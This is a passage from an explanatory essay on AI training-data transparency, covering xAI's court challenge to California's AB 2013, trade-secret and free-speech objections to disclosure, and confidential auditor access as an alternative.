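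A court could still strike down the Californian law. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to block it. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges heard arguments on 18 November, and Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The disclosure duty therefore remains in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary suspension, so even a ruling for California wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

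### Arguments over fuller disclosure

Companies most often object that their data is a trade secret. In a complaint quoted by Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company later argued that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what to collect. The judge wasn't persuaded, and in an order quoted by Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

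The objection is stronger for a small demonstration set than for a list of websites. A competitor who obtained a set as carefully selected as LIMO's could train on it the same day. But anyone can already collect an assistant's replies by asking it questions, so secrecy protects a released product's style less than it protects the solution to a difficult maths problem. Companies could also publish much of the record without the replies. A competitor would gain little from learning that two people reviewed each example, or that a writer disagreed with 6 of the 200.

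People might also exploit what they read. If a published set has many refusals about explosives and none about poisons, someone might try poisons first. Developers have good reason to withhold such examples, but that reason hardly applies to a message about a deposit. OpenAI's public prompts for testing adherence let others repeat its measurements, but a company could also train on them and raise its score without making the model more reliable. Keeping a second, private set of prompts would make this easier to detect.

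Naming writers could expose them to harassment, especially if they write about abortion, religion or war. Hired writers are particularly vulnerable because they may have had no say in the position they were told to express. Identifying writers by a code, as OpenAssistant does, protects them better than using their names, but less well if the team is tiny and the company's staff list is public. There is more reason to name the people who set the policy, because outsiders need to know who made a decision more than who typed the reply. Anthropic has already named the people who wrote its constitution.

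In the United States, disclosure requirements also raise free-speech questions. xAI argues that AB 2013 compels it to speak and wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California regards the required summaries as factual statements about a product and wants a more lenient test. The district judge chose an intermediate test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten California's SB 53 and AI transparency laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or on the law's vagueness would probably do less damage to other transparency laws.

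Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls AB 2013 modest on its face but thinks the constitutional arguments are worth following. A law requiring rationale notes would be much easier to challenge, because an explanation of why an assistant should or shouldn't criticise a religion expresses a view, whereas the number of examples in a set is a fact. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Courts could also block a requirement to publish the writing guide for an assistant's political replies.

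Courts may also accept one part of a disclosure scheme and reject another. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. At the xAI hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

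The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which normally defends speech against government interference, filed a brief supporting California's disclosure law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that people need this information as consumers and citizens. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), points out that the law doesn't require developers to publish source code or model weights. CAIDP also joined AI researchers in a brief arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). That is a good argument for some disclosure, but it doesn't establish how much should be public.

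Giving auditors confidential access would avoid many of these problems. On the company's premises, an auditor could read the whole set, the writing guide and the notes, and compare the file with a hash published before training. The auditor could then report counts instead of text, for example: "Of 200 demonstrations, 188 name the rule they serve, and nine contradict the published specification." This would tell a competitor almost nothing and wouldn't identify the writers. If the company agreed voluntarily, the audit wouldn't compel speech either.

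The public would have to trust the auditor, whom the company might choose and pay. The auditor might also share the company's view of what a reasonable reply looks like and overlook a controversial one. Publishing a few examples would help people outside the profession judge for themselves, provided the auditor picks them at random from everything that is safe to release. OpenAI itself chose which PALMS examples to publish.
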